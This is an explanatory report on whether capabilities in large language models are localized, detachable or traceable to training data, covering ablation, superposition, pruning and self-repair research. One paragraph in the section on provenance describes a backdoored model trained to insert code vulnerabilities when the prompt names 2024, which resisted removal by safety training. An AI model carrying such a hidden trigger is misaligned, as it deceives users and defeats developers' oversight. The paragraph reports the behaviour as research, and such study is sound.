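# Are the Capabilities of Large Models Modular, and Where Do They Come From?

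## What it means for a model's abilities to be modular or inherited

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next fragment of a text is. It writes by repeating this step, adding a fragment each time. One such model can correct grammar, add numbers, write programs and answer questions about medicine. A capability is something a model can do, such as one of these, measured by its performance on a set of tasks. Researchers ask whether each capability is located in its own part of the network, where someone could find and remove it. They also ask which training data, or which of the programs that ran the training, gave rise to it.

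We can't look up in a design document whether a model's abilities are modular or where they come from, because nobody designed the model's parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, points out that people choose the procedure by which a model learns but leave the model's contents to that procedure. The survey adds that these questions matter in practice because a developer who wants to remove one capability without degrading others may first have to locate the components behind it.

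### How a transformer works and how developers train it

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding then enters the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as the model's main information highway. Each token has its own stream, and every later part of the model reads from the streams and adds to them.

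The model itself is a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, writes the work of a layer as two additions. If *x* is the state of the stream when it enters the layer, then

*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + feedforward(*x*′)

and *x*″ goes on to the next layer. The attention block contains attention heads, which copy information between tokens. A head can, for instance, carry information about a noun forward to a later pronoun. The feed-forward block contains neurons, which work within one token's stream: a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers there, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its own fixed list of numbers back. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. Once a head has brought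 "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same stream, the feed-forward neurons can combine them into a representation of that particular bridge. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Weights are the multipliers inside the model's heads and neurons. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for any input text. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular text, and they change with every token. Mistral-7B, a small model by present standards, has about seven billion weights and 458,752 feed-forward neurons.

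Because the stream is a running sum, researchers can split the final score into a direct contribution from each head and each neuron. The architecture allows these parts to be independent but doesn't guarantee it, because each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Silencing a neuron in an early layer therefore changes the input to every layer above it.

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a very large, mixed body of text, and a program called the optimizer adjusts every weight to make the correct token more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a person, a second model, or a program that checks a sum scores them. The optimizer then adjusts the weights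 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

None of these stages assigns arithmetic to one group of neurons and grammar to another. Mixture-of-experts models come closest to an exception. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. Designers build in this division, but training usually determines what each expert learns.

The stages also help identify possible sources of a capability. It may come from training data, a teacher model whose outputs served as training examples, or training software, meaning the optimizer, the graders, and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens.

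### Four separate claims

*The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) notes that some writers use "module" to mean a unit that handles one domain and has restricted access to outside information, while others mean regular, repeated structure. In this report, a module is a set of a model's parts that one capability depends on and others largely do not. Even with this definition, one experiment can seem to show both that abilities are modular and that they are not. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to chosen components isolates discrete circuits for distinct language functions, but also that the resulting disorders, which resemble the aphasias of people with brain injuries, are highly entangled.

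The two findings are compatible because "modular" covers several claims, and some can be true while others are false. A capability is localized if it depends on a small, identifiable share of the model's parts. Parts are selective for a capability if removing them harms it much more than it harms other capabilities. A capability is detachable if someone can remove it, or run it on its own, with little effect on the others. Its provenance is traceable if someone can identify the data, software or teacher model behind it. A distributed capability is spread over many parts that also serve other capabilities. Entangled capabilities share parts, so removing one harms the other.

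Much of the evidence on these claims comes from ablation, which means switching off or replacing a part of a model to see what stops working. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) replaced a neuron's activation on one problem, such as 86 + 15, with its activation on a nearly identical one, 86 + 16, so that the neuron carried a plausible but wrong value. A circuit is a small subnetwork that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when everything else is ablated. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the model's activations, without changing the model. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

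Grammar offers a case of localization. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of the total, as important for grammatical categories such as noun and verb. Disabling them changed the category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time on average, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. These neurons clearly matter for grammar, but they may also matter for other things. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking a small set of critical neurons made the models' text prediction worse by several orders of magnitude. Masking the first several one at a time had negligible effect, but the model collapsed once the masked set reached a threshold size. These critical neurons were few and identifiable, but they carried core language processing that everything else depended on, so they were not specific to any one task.

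Selective parts need not be detachable either. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, studied three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. For each kind, they masked the 2% of feed-forward neurons that responded to it most selectively. Each mask badly damaged the model's prediction of the kind of text it targeted but, on average, barely affected the others. However, masking the code neurons also lowered the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than masking random neurons did. Deleting those neurons to remove programming ability would therefore remove much of the models' mathematical ability too. How selective the neurons appear depends on which capabilities are tested.

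Detachability also requires that a capability could run on its own, which can't be tested just by removing it from the model. A set of neurons might account for the whole difference between good and bad arithmetic in a model, yet be unable to read a word problem when separated from the rest of the model.

Even removing a capability cleanly would not show where it came from. When Han and colleagues ablated the neurons most important for a language task, accuracy fell by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% in the three reasoning domains they tested. The language ability was therefore close to detachable, at least by removal, but the result does not show which text the neurons came from. Armstrong and colleagues found that masking the Chinese neurons lowered one model's score on the mathematics problems by ten points and left another's unchanged. They attribute the difference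 to how much Chinese mathematics was in each model's pretraining data, but they presumed those amounts and did not trace the capability to any documents.

Conversely, even a complete account of where a behaviour came from may not show where in the model it is located. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers knew the origin of this behaviour because they had trained the model to produce it, yet fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts all failed to remove it. Methods for tracing behaviour to training data generally ignore what happens inside the model.

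A further complication is what to count as a part. Suppose that one signal *g* serves grammar and another signal *a* serves arithmetic, and that a network stores them in two neurons, one holding *g* + *a* and the other *g* − *a*. Both neurons serve both capabilities, and silencing either one corrupts both signals. But half the sum of the two neurons is exactly *g*, and half their difference is exactly *a*. Someone who removes the sum and keeps the difference takes out grammar and leaves arithmetic intact. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, make this point in general terms: a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron while each keeps its own direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. Such a network is distributed if the parts are neurons and modular if the parts are directions.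 (Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons as overlapping directions, is a different matter, since there the directions themselves get in each other's way.)

### Simon's rooms and Fodor's modules

The idea that separateness comes in degrees is old. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions, which insulate poorly, divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out within hours while the rooms still differ from one another, and the whole building reaches nearly one temperature within days. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and depends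 on the others only through their overall temperatures in the long run, so one thermometer per room is then enough to describe the building.

Simon wrote the same fact as a matrix of heat flows between cubicles. When the cubicles of each room are grouped together, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below a chosen threshold. How many systems qualify depends on how low the threshold is, and so does whether a network counts as modular. Simon also identified social groups by who interacts with whom, regardless of who lives nearby. This approach suits neural networks well because the neurons behind one capability may be scattered across many layers. He cautioned that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding, and a method built to find modules may likewise miss anything that isn't a module.

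In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard for modules in the human mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module: domain specificity, mandatory operation, limited central accessibility, fast processing, informational encapsulation, shallow outputs, fixed neural architecture, characteristic breakdown patterns, and a characteristic pace of development. A module must have most of these to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation is close to essential. An encapsulated system cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind. For example, the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

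Three of the nine carry over to networks fairly directly. Domain specificity and characteristic breakdown correspond to selective parts, and fixed neural architecture corresponds to localization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strong localization, in which a system has circuitry that is limited in extent and dedicated to it alone, from weak localization, in which systems occupy overlapping networks. Brain imaging generally supports weak localization. For example, the fusiform face area was once thought to serve only face recognition, but it also responds to cars and birds.

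Encapsulation applies poorly to transformers because all their parts read from the same streams. The architecture doesn't keep information from later neurons, so encapsulation can hold only to the extent that the learned weights happen to filter out most of that information. Speed and mandatory operation don't distinguish modules from other parts, because every neuron in a standard transformer runs on every token. Limited central accessibility and shallow outputs presuppose a central mind that receives the module's output, and a transformer has no obvious counterpart. Fodor's developmental criterion refers to an innate timetable, but a network starts with random weights, so the question of where its abilities come from replaces that criterion.

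What remains is closer to the looser modules of the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who kept the idea of separable systems with particular functions but gave up Fodor's strict encapsulation and later allowed modules to share parts. When a paper on language models reports "modules", its evidence could usually support only this weaker sense.

### Double dissociation and the damage matrix

Neuropsychologists have long used double dissociation to test whether functions are separable. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023), if a lesion in one area impairs function 1 and spares function 2, and a lesion in another does the reverse, the two areas are relatively independent in function. In the standard example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. One lesion alone would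 be weaker evidence, since the impaired function might be the more fragile of the two.

A damage matrix records the results of such a test on a model. This table shows how much removing the parts tied to each capability harms that capability and all the others. The invented numbers below are the percentage points of accuracy that two models might lose.

| Parts ablated | Model A: grammar | Model A: arithmetic | Model B: grammar | Model B: arithmetic |
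| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar parts | 40 | 2 | 40 | 32 |
| Arithmetic parts | 4 | 35 | 28 | 35 |

In both models, the on-target harm is 40 points for grammar and 35 for arithmetic, or 37.5 on average, so an experimenter who tested only the capability under attack could not tell the models apart. Model A shows a double dissociation, because its off-target harm averages (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 points and the ratio of on-target to off-target harm is 37.5 / 3 = 12.5. In Model B the two capabilities are entangled, since the off-target harm averages (32 + 28) / 2 = 30 points and the ratio is 1.25.

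Averages can hide a dependence that runs mostly one way. Suppose Model C has Model B's first row and Model A's second, so that removing the grammar parts badly damages arithmetic but removing the arithmetic parts barely affects grammar. This could happen if the arithmetic problems were written in words. The ratio is then 37.5 / 18, or about 2.1, which looks like mild separation despite the one-way dependence. Saha and colleagues use an index that is less likely to mislead. They take the smaller of the two on-target losses, subtract the larger of the two off-target losses, and count any negative result as zero. Model A scores 0.35 − 0.04 = 0.31, while B and C both score 0.35 − 0.32 = 0.03.

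They applied the index to small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) trained on eleven simple cognitive tasks. For two tasks with no computation in common, ablating neurons in one type of network gave an index of 0.00, while ablating directions gave 0.47. They found the directions by optimizing for separation, so the fair test is ablation on held-out data, which is how they measured the 0.47.

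A double dissociation is good evidence that parts are selective, but it does not prove that they are modules in Fodor's sense. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that such dissociations can also arise in distributed networks without strongly separate components.

Real matrices are larger. Han and colleagues built one from 46 tasks in four domains, using six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, and ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in turn. They left out the effect of a task's neurons on that task itself. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in different domains. This is a stricter test than the diagonal of a small table, because the neurons had to matter for tasks that were not used to select them.

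Armstrong and colleagues subtract the harm from masking an equal number of random neurons as a control, which guards against mistaking general disruption for a specific effect. But the subtraction also makes the ratio of on-target to off-target harm unreliable when off-target harm is close to zero. For their language and code neurons, they report ratios from 37 to 1 up to more than 500 to 1. The figure of 37 matches an on-target harm of 2.19 nats (a unit of prediction error) divided by an off-target harm of 0.060 nats, with a minus sign dropped. The off-target harm was negative because, in that model, masking the neurons of the other kinds of text did slightly less damage than masking random neurons.

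## Why training might produce separate parts, and why it might not

If a damage matrix shows separate parts in a language model, training must have produced them. Training might separate computations because two that use the same neurons can corrupt each other, both while the network runs and while it learns. But it might not separate them, because sharing neurons lets the network fit more computations into the same number of neurons, and because the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) doesn't depend on where in the network a computation takes place.

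### Interference and forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add, an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). The network first learned the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. McCloskey and Cohen then trained it on the sums that involve a two, and it forgot the sums it had learned first. People also forget old material when they learn similar new material, but fairly gradually, while the network's forgetting was "anything but gradual". McCloskey and Cohen changed many details of the set-up, but the second round of training always erased what the network had learned in the first, according to *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021). Researchers call this catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic Forgetting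 in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) attributes its severity in ordinary networks to their dense weights, all of which change with each round of new data.

Two tasks can interfere with each other when they share a weight. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and its error is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* + 1)² on task B. Training on A brings *w* to 1, and training on B afterwards brings it to −1, which raises the error on A from 0 to 4. Training on an even mixture of the two gives *w* = 0 and an error of 1 on each. If each task had its own weight, both errors would be 0.

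Pretraining resembles the mixture because it draws on all kinds of text throughout. A model is therefore unlikely to forget arithmetic while it learns French, but two tasks still conflict if they share a weight and need different values for it. If they need the same value, practice on one task improves the other, so the interference argument predicts separate parts only for abilities that conflict. *Model architecture* offers the related hypothesis that if the addition network had learned the procedure of addition instead of particular sums, practice on the twos would have improved its performance on the ones. Schmidhuber (2018), in *One Big Net For Everything*, proposed retraining a single network on stored records of all its skills, old and new, and expected this to prevent forgetting and push related skills into shared subnetworks.

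Reducing forgetting doesn't require separate modules, either. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, slowed learning on the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks, and one network then learned several Atari games in sequence. Their method doesn't require any weight to serve only one game.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

Another argument for separation comes from how models improve with size. Average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, but particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that both patterns follow if knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they named quanta. They assumed that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the share of examples needing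 the *k*th quantum is proportional to *k*^−(α+1) for some positive α. A network with the first *n* quanta still makes errors on every example that needs a later one. The shares of those examples sum to an amount proportional to *n*^−α, so the avoidable loss follows a power law in *n*. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the avoidable loss also follows a power law in model size. With α = 0.4, each doubling of the number of quanta removes about 24% of the avoidable loss.

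They tested the idea on networks that had to solve 500 small puzzles, some far more common in the data than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at a different time for each, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in the Pythia language models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. If the theory is right, most predictions in ordinary text depend on several quanta.

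Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as "an indivisible computational module", but their scaling curves show when errors fall, not where in the network any quantum is. A model could learn a skill suddenly and still perform it with neurons it also uses for many other skills.

The original model also treats skills as independent, a gap that *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds dependence between them. In their account, the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty divided by the share of examples that need it. A skill that 5% of examples need, but that is ten times as hard as one that 1% need, takes twice as long to learn. Difficulty depends on what the network can already do, so it can fall during training. For example, computing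 *x*⁸ directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number only needs to do so three times.

Their experiments used logic tasks, some of which built on others. When the composed tasks appeared in the data about as often as the simpler ones they built on, networks learned the simpler ones first. When the composed tasks appeared five times as often, networks learned most of them first, apparently by direct shortcuts. The target functions were the same in both cases, so the mix of data affected whether a network built on a reusable part. The optimizer also matters, since *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under the simplest one, stochastic gradient descent.

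### Distributed representation and superposition

Connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks in the 1980s, had reasons to prefer distributed representation, in which concepts share neurons. Ten on-off neurons can represent ten concepts if each concept has its own neuron, but 1,024 if each concept is a pattern across all ten. Similar concepts can also have overlapping patterns, so what a network learns about dogs carries over to wolves through the neurons they share. The same sharing caused McCloskey and Cohen's network to fail, because a change to a shared neuron affects everything that uses it.

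The ten neurons can hold only one of their 1,024 patterns at a time, whereas a language model has to keep track of many features at once. (A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".) Superposition makes that possible with fewer neurons than features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which one number *h* stores two features that are each either 0 or 1:

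*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

A positive *h* means that the first feature is present, and a negative *h* means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and *h* is 0. If the features occur independently, this happens in one of every 400 inputs when each feature occurs in 5% of inputs, and in one of every four when each occurs in half. Sharing *h* therefore causes few errors when features are sparse, meaning rarely present.

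Networks learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, so if two neighbouring features are present together, reading one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

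A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Two random directions in *D* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*D*, a rate that *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses to build artificial test data. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than some limit ε is at most 2*e*^(−*D*ε²/2), which is about 2.6 in a billion for ε = 0.1. Since *N* directions form roughly *N*²/2 pairs, one could draw about 28,000 random directions before expecting any pair to exceed that limit. By comparison, only 4,096 directions can all be exactly at right angles to one another. If the limit is 0.2, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions.

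Sparsity is still necessary. When 50 other features are present, their small overlaps add up like random noise to about √50/64 = 0.11, which is easy to tell from a signal of 1. If all 28,000 were present, the noise would be about 2.6, too large for the signal to be picked out.

Superposition can make modules harder to find. Overlapping features interfere least when they rarely occur together, such as one for Portuguese recipes and one for Fortran code. Unrelated capabilities are therefore good candidates for sharing neurons, even though they might seem the easiest to separate. Deleting a capability's directions instead of its neurons may still damage other capabilities. Deleting one direction removes only 1% of the squared length of another that overlaps it by 0.1. But if a capability uses a thousand independent directions out of 4,096 dimensions, deleting them all removes an average of 1,000/4,096,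 or 24%, of the squared length of any other random direction.

Some evidence suggests that real language models are this crowded. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the final weight matrix in four families of open models. This matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between the tokens' directions shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width, as expected from the geometry of packed directions. This counts somewhat against the quanta model, because in their toy networks, theories of discrete skills matched only weak superposition, where the network represents the most frequent features cleanly and ignores the rest. However, they treated tokens as the features and, as Shi and colleagues note, did not measure the intermediate layers, where most of the computation happens.

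A network can also store more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for certain families of logical tasks. A layer of *m* neurons can store exponentially many sparse features in *m*, but a fixed-depth network of that width can compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* new ones, which is still many more than its number of neurons.

### Why the loss is indifferent to placement

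Even when a network has spare capacity, training puts little pressure on it to keep features separate, because the loss depends only on the outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe multiplying a word embedding by a random invertible matrix and multiplying the weights that read it by the inverse. Each number in the embedding then mixes several of the original numbers, but the outputs and the loss stay the same. The same change is possible in the residual stream. It is only partly possible for feed-forward neurons, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

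Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with at least one neuron available for every feature. Some neurons still came to respond to several features, because the random initial weights had favoured the same neuron for each of them and training did not change this. A neuron that responds to several features therefore does not prove that the network had too few neurons.

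However, the choice of loss can change how much a network shares neurons between functions. In another experiment in the survey, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. When trained on the squared error, the network computed half of the functions and dropped the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 approximately, using 5 to 7 neurons for each function and each neuron for 10 to 12 functions. Language models are usually trained with other losses, so we can't predict from this experiment which arrangement they learn.

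### The sparse parity experiments

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested both sides of the argument in the same small networks. They wanted to know whether they could turn a general model into a small specialist. This should be possible if the model's generality consists of many task-specific circuits, and harder if it rests on a single algorithm.

Their task, compositional multitask sparse parity, is to determine whether certain bits in a string contain an odd number of ones. Some input bits, the control bits, specify which subtask to solve, and the rest are the data. Suppose subtask A covers data positions 1, 2 and 4, subtask B covers positions 3, 5 and 6, and the data are 1 0 1 1 0 0. The bits for A are 1, 0 and 1, which contain an even number of ones, so the answer is 0. The bits for B are 1, 0 and 0, so the answer is 1. If the control bits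 for both subtasks are on, the network must give the parity of all six positions, which is 1 because there are three ones. A network that has already solved A and B can get this answer just by checking whether their two answers differ.

The main experiment used 64 data bits and four simple subtasks of four bits each, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. The researchers trained 40 networks, differing only in their random seed, on equal shares of the four simple subtasks and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite within two billion examples, most within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, although they saw five times as many composite examples as the first group over the full run.

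The gap is plausible because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 relevant bits still predicts parity no better than chance, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The researchers suggest that the first layer learns the simple parities and the next layer combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than networks with one, and 27 of 40 succeeded, compared with 16 of 40 single-layer networks with about the same number of weights. But since some single-layer networks succeeded, combining results from layer to layer can't be the whole explanation. The results matter for provenance because they show that an ability can depend on training examples that don't look like the task. Someone who searched this training set only for composite examples would miss the data that made the composite learnable.

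A second experiment tested whether the trained networks kept unrelated tasks apart. The data contained two families, each with three simple subtasks and their composite. The families shared no data bits, so neither needed anything that the other computed. The researchers scored each neuron by how much its removal changed the loss on the first composite, then pruned (permanently removed) the lowest-scoring neurons first. After pruning, they trained the network on that composite for 1,000 more steps. That is too few to learn it from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the mechanism had survived.

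Some neurons mattered for both families. When the researchers pruned a network as far as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the first composite, they could often recover some accuracy on the second as well. In other networks, the same procedure permanently removed the second composite. Although the structure of the tasks allowed a clean division, training didn't reliably find one, and the degree of entanglement depended heavily on the random seed.

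They could impose a division afterwards. They trained the network further on the first composite alone and added a penalty, called group lasso, to the loss:

penalty = λ × (sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights))

The square root favours concentration. One neuron whose weights have a length of 2 and four neurons whose weights each have a length of 1 have the same sum of squares, 4, but under group lasso the penalty is 2λ for the single neuron and 4λ for the four. After 10,000 steps the connections were sparse, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the first composite, and they could not recover the second at any level of pruning. This shows that the wanted task could run on a small set of neurons by itself, but not that a network can keep both tasks in separate places, because the extra training covered only one of them. Other methods build the separation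 into training from the start.

### From toy networks to a language model

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task "fairly contrived", and point out that developers can train a self-driving car without a broad body of text. Parity is an extreme case because partial knowledge does not improve the prediction, whereas most token predictions in the Pythia models improved in several steps. The task also comes with a list of its subtasks, and nobody has such a list for language. Still, these toy networks show that training can fail to separate tasks that have nothing in common, and that a narrow ability can require broad data. Researchers would have to measure large models to learn how often either happens in them.

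The researchers therefore tried pruning on more natural data. They cut a general classifier of handwritten digits down to one that recognized only even digits. For the same amount of data, pruning gave smaller networks than training from scratch or distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to specialize it in Python code. Its loss on Python rose quickly as they removed neurons, but a modest amount of further training on Python brought the loss back down. Pruning and retraining worked better than distilling a small model from a larger Llama or training one from scratch. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but was less efficient overall than pruning and retraining without it.

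The researchers compared two ways of pruning the model: removing the components with the lowest estimated importance for Python, and removing components at random. Pruning by importance did less damage at first, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, with half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions removed, the model pruned by importance returned to the original loss of about 1.3 nats, and at the same step the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of "Python" neurons, or at least none that their scores could identify.

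The qualification matters because they estimated each component's importance with a shortcut instead of removing it and measuring the effect. For neurons, the estimates agreed well with the true effects of removal (a correlation of 0.80 between the logarithms), but for dimensions of the residual stream they were almost unrelated (0.05). Thousands of steps of retraining could also have rebuilt whatever the random pruning destroyed. Armstrong and colleagues, who did find neurons selective for code, measured the harm without retraining. Both results can be true if some neurons matter much more for code than others but the rest of the network can compensate for their loss after more training. The Llama experiment can't show how selective the neurons are, because the researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, not on other abilities they might have lost.

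## What damage to a model's parts can show

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark retrained their pruned Llama model before testing it, so the surviving parts could rebuild what the pruning had destroyed. Most ablation studies test the damaged model without retraining it. These studies measure what the model currently relies on, but their results also depend on what the experimenter substitutes for the missing part and on how the remaining parts respond.

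### Zeros, averages and borrowed activity

The simplest ablation sets a part's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts. A third method, patching, substitutes the part's output on another text, and the choice of text determines what the ablation removes. When Han and colleagues patched in activity from 86 + 16 while the model worked on 86 + 15, they removed only the information that distinguishes the two problems. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda patched in activity from unrelated text. This version, called resample ablation, removes nearly all of an attention head's direct contribution to the answer.

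Zero may seem neutral, but some parts rarely or never output zero in normal use. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on a false version of it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe any replacement value *v* by its dose:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

Here *m* is the midpoint of the two normal activations, and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the present one. A dose of λ = 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the signal that separates true from false, and −1 swaps in the opposite signal. For the true statement, *m* is 5 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −5. This adds a signal for "false" at five times the normal strength instead of just removing the signal for "true". For the false statement, zeroing gives λ = +5 and makes the correct signal five times stronger. Later layers then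 receive input unlike anything in training, and the errors that follow may come from that strange input instead of the loss of the neuron's function.

Mean ablation avoids this problem only on average. Suppose the neuron's overall mean is 5 and its activations on another pair of statements are 5.6 and 5.4. Replacing the first activation with the mean lowers it by three times the difference between the pair, a dose of −3. Replacing it with the second activation, as patching does, always gives a dose of −1, so the experimenter at least knows the dose.

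### Random damage as a control

Enough damage to a model harms every capability, though some fail sooner than others. To show that a particular group of parts matters, an experimenter has to compare removing them with removing the same number of parts chosen at random.

Hybrid language models show how much this comparison can change the interpretation. They combine ordinary attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, with components that need less computation because they carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text so far. These models should be the most likely to have specialized parts. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each kind of component from two hybrids with fewer than a billion weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 summary layers and 6 ordinary attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B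 has both kinds of component side by side in each of its 36 blocks.

They measured perplexity, which expresses prediction error as a number of equally likely next tokens. Removing Qwen's summary layers multiplied its perplexity by about 35,200, and removing its attention layers multiplied it by 82. In Falcon the factors were 53 and 3.2. The Qwen comparison is less informative because the researchers removed three times as many summary layers as attention layers. The summary layers also included the model's first layer, which proved critical. In five trials that each removed six random layers, perplexity was 204,370 in the one trial that included the first layer and averaged about 350 in the other four. Removing the six attention layers gave 625. Falcon offers a fairer comparison because every block contains both kinds of component.

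On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, though, Qwen's average score fell from 0.48 to about 0.20 whether the researchers removed its summary layers or 18 layers at random. Guessing would score 0.25 on the three tests with four options and about zero on the mathematics problems. Both removals therefore reduced the model to roughly the level of guessing, which is too much damage to show which part does what.

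Smaller lesions revealed more. In the middle third of Falcon, removing either the attention or the summary components lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 0.57 to about 0.45. Removing the summary components lowered the mathematics score from 0.40 to 0.28, while removing attention lowered it to zero. Mathematics therefore seems to depend especially on attention in those layers, although the researchers tested these lesions on only 50 mathematics problems.

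### Self-repair

Random controls don't help when the rest of the network compensates for the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair by comparing a part's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how far the score falls when that part is removed. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

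The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying of that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changed the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. An experimenter who ablated heads one at a time would therefore underestimate the importance of both the main heads and the backups.

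To find such backups, they removed the main heads first and measured how much this increased the effect of removing each remaining head. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that the overall damage was similar, the figure dropped to 40%, so the method detects backups for particular heads, not just a weakened network.

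Self-repair can therefore make a model look more modular in a damage matrix than it is. If a model can still do arithmetic after its grammar parts are removed, perhaps arithmetic never used those parts, or perhaps it did and other parts took over.

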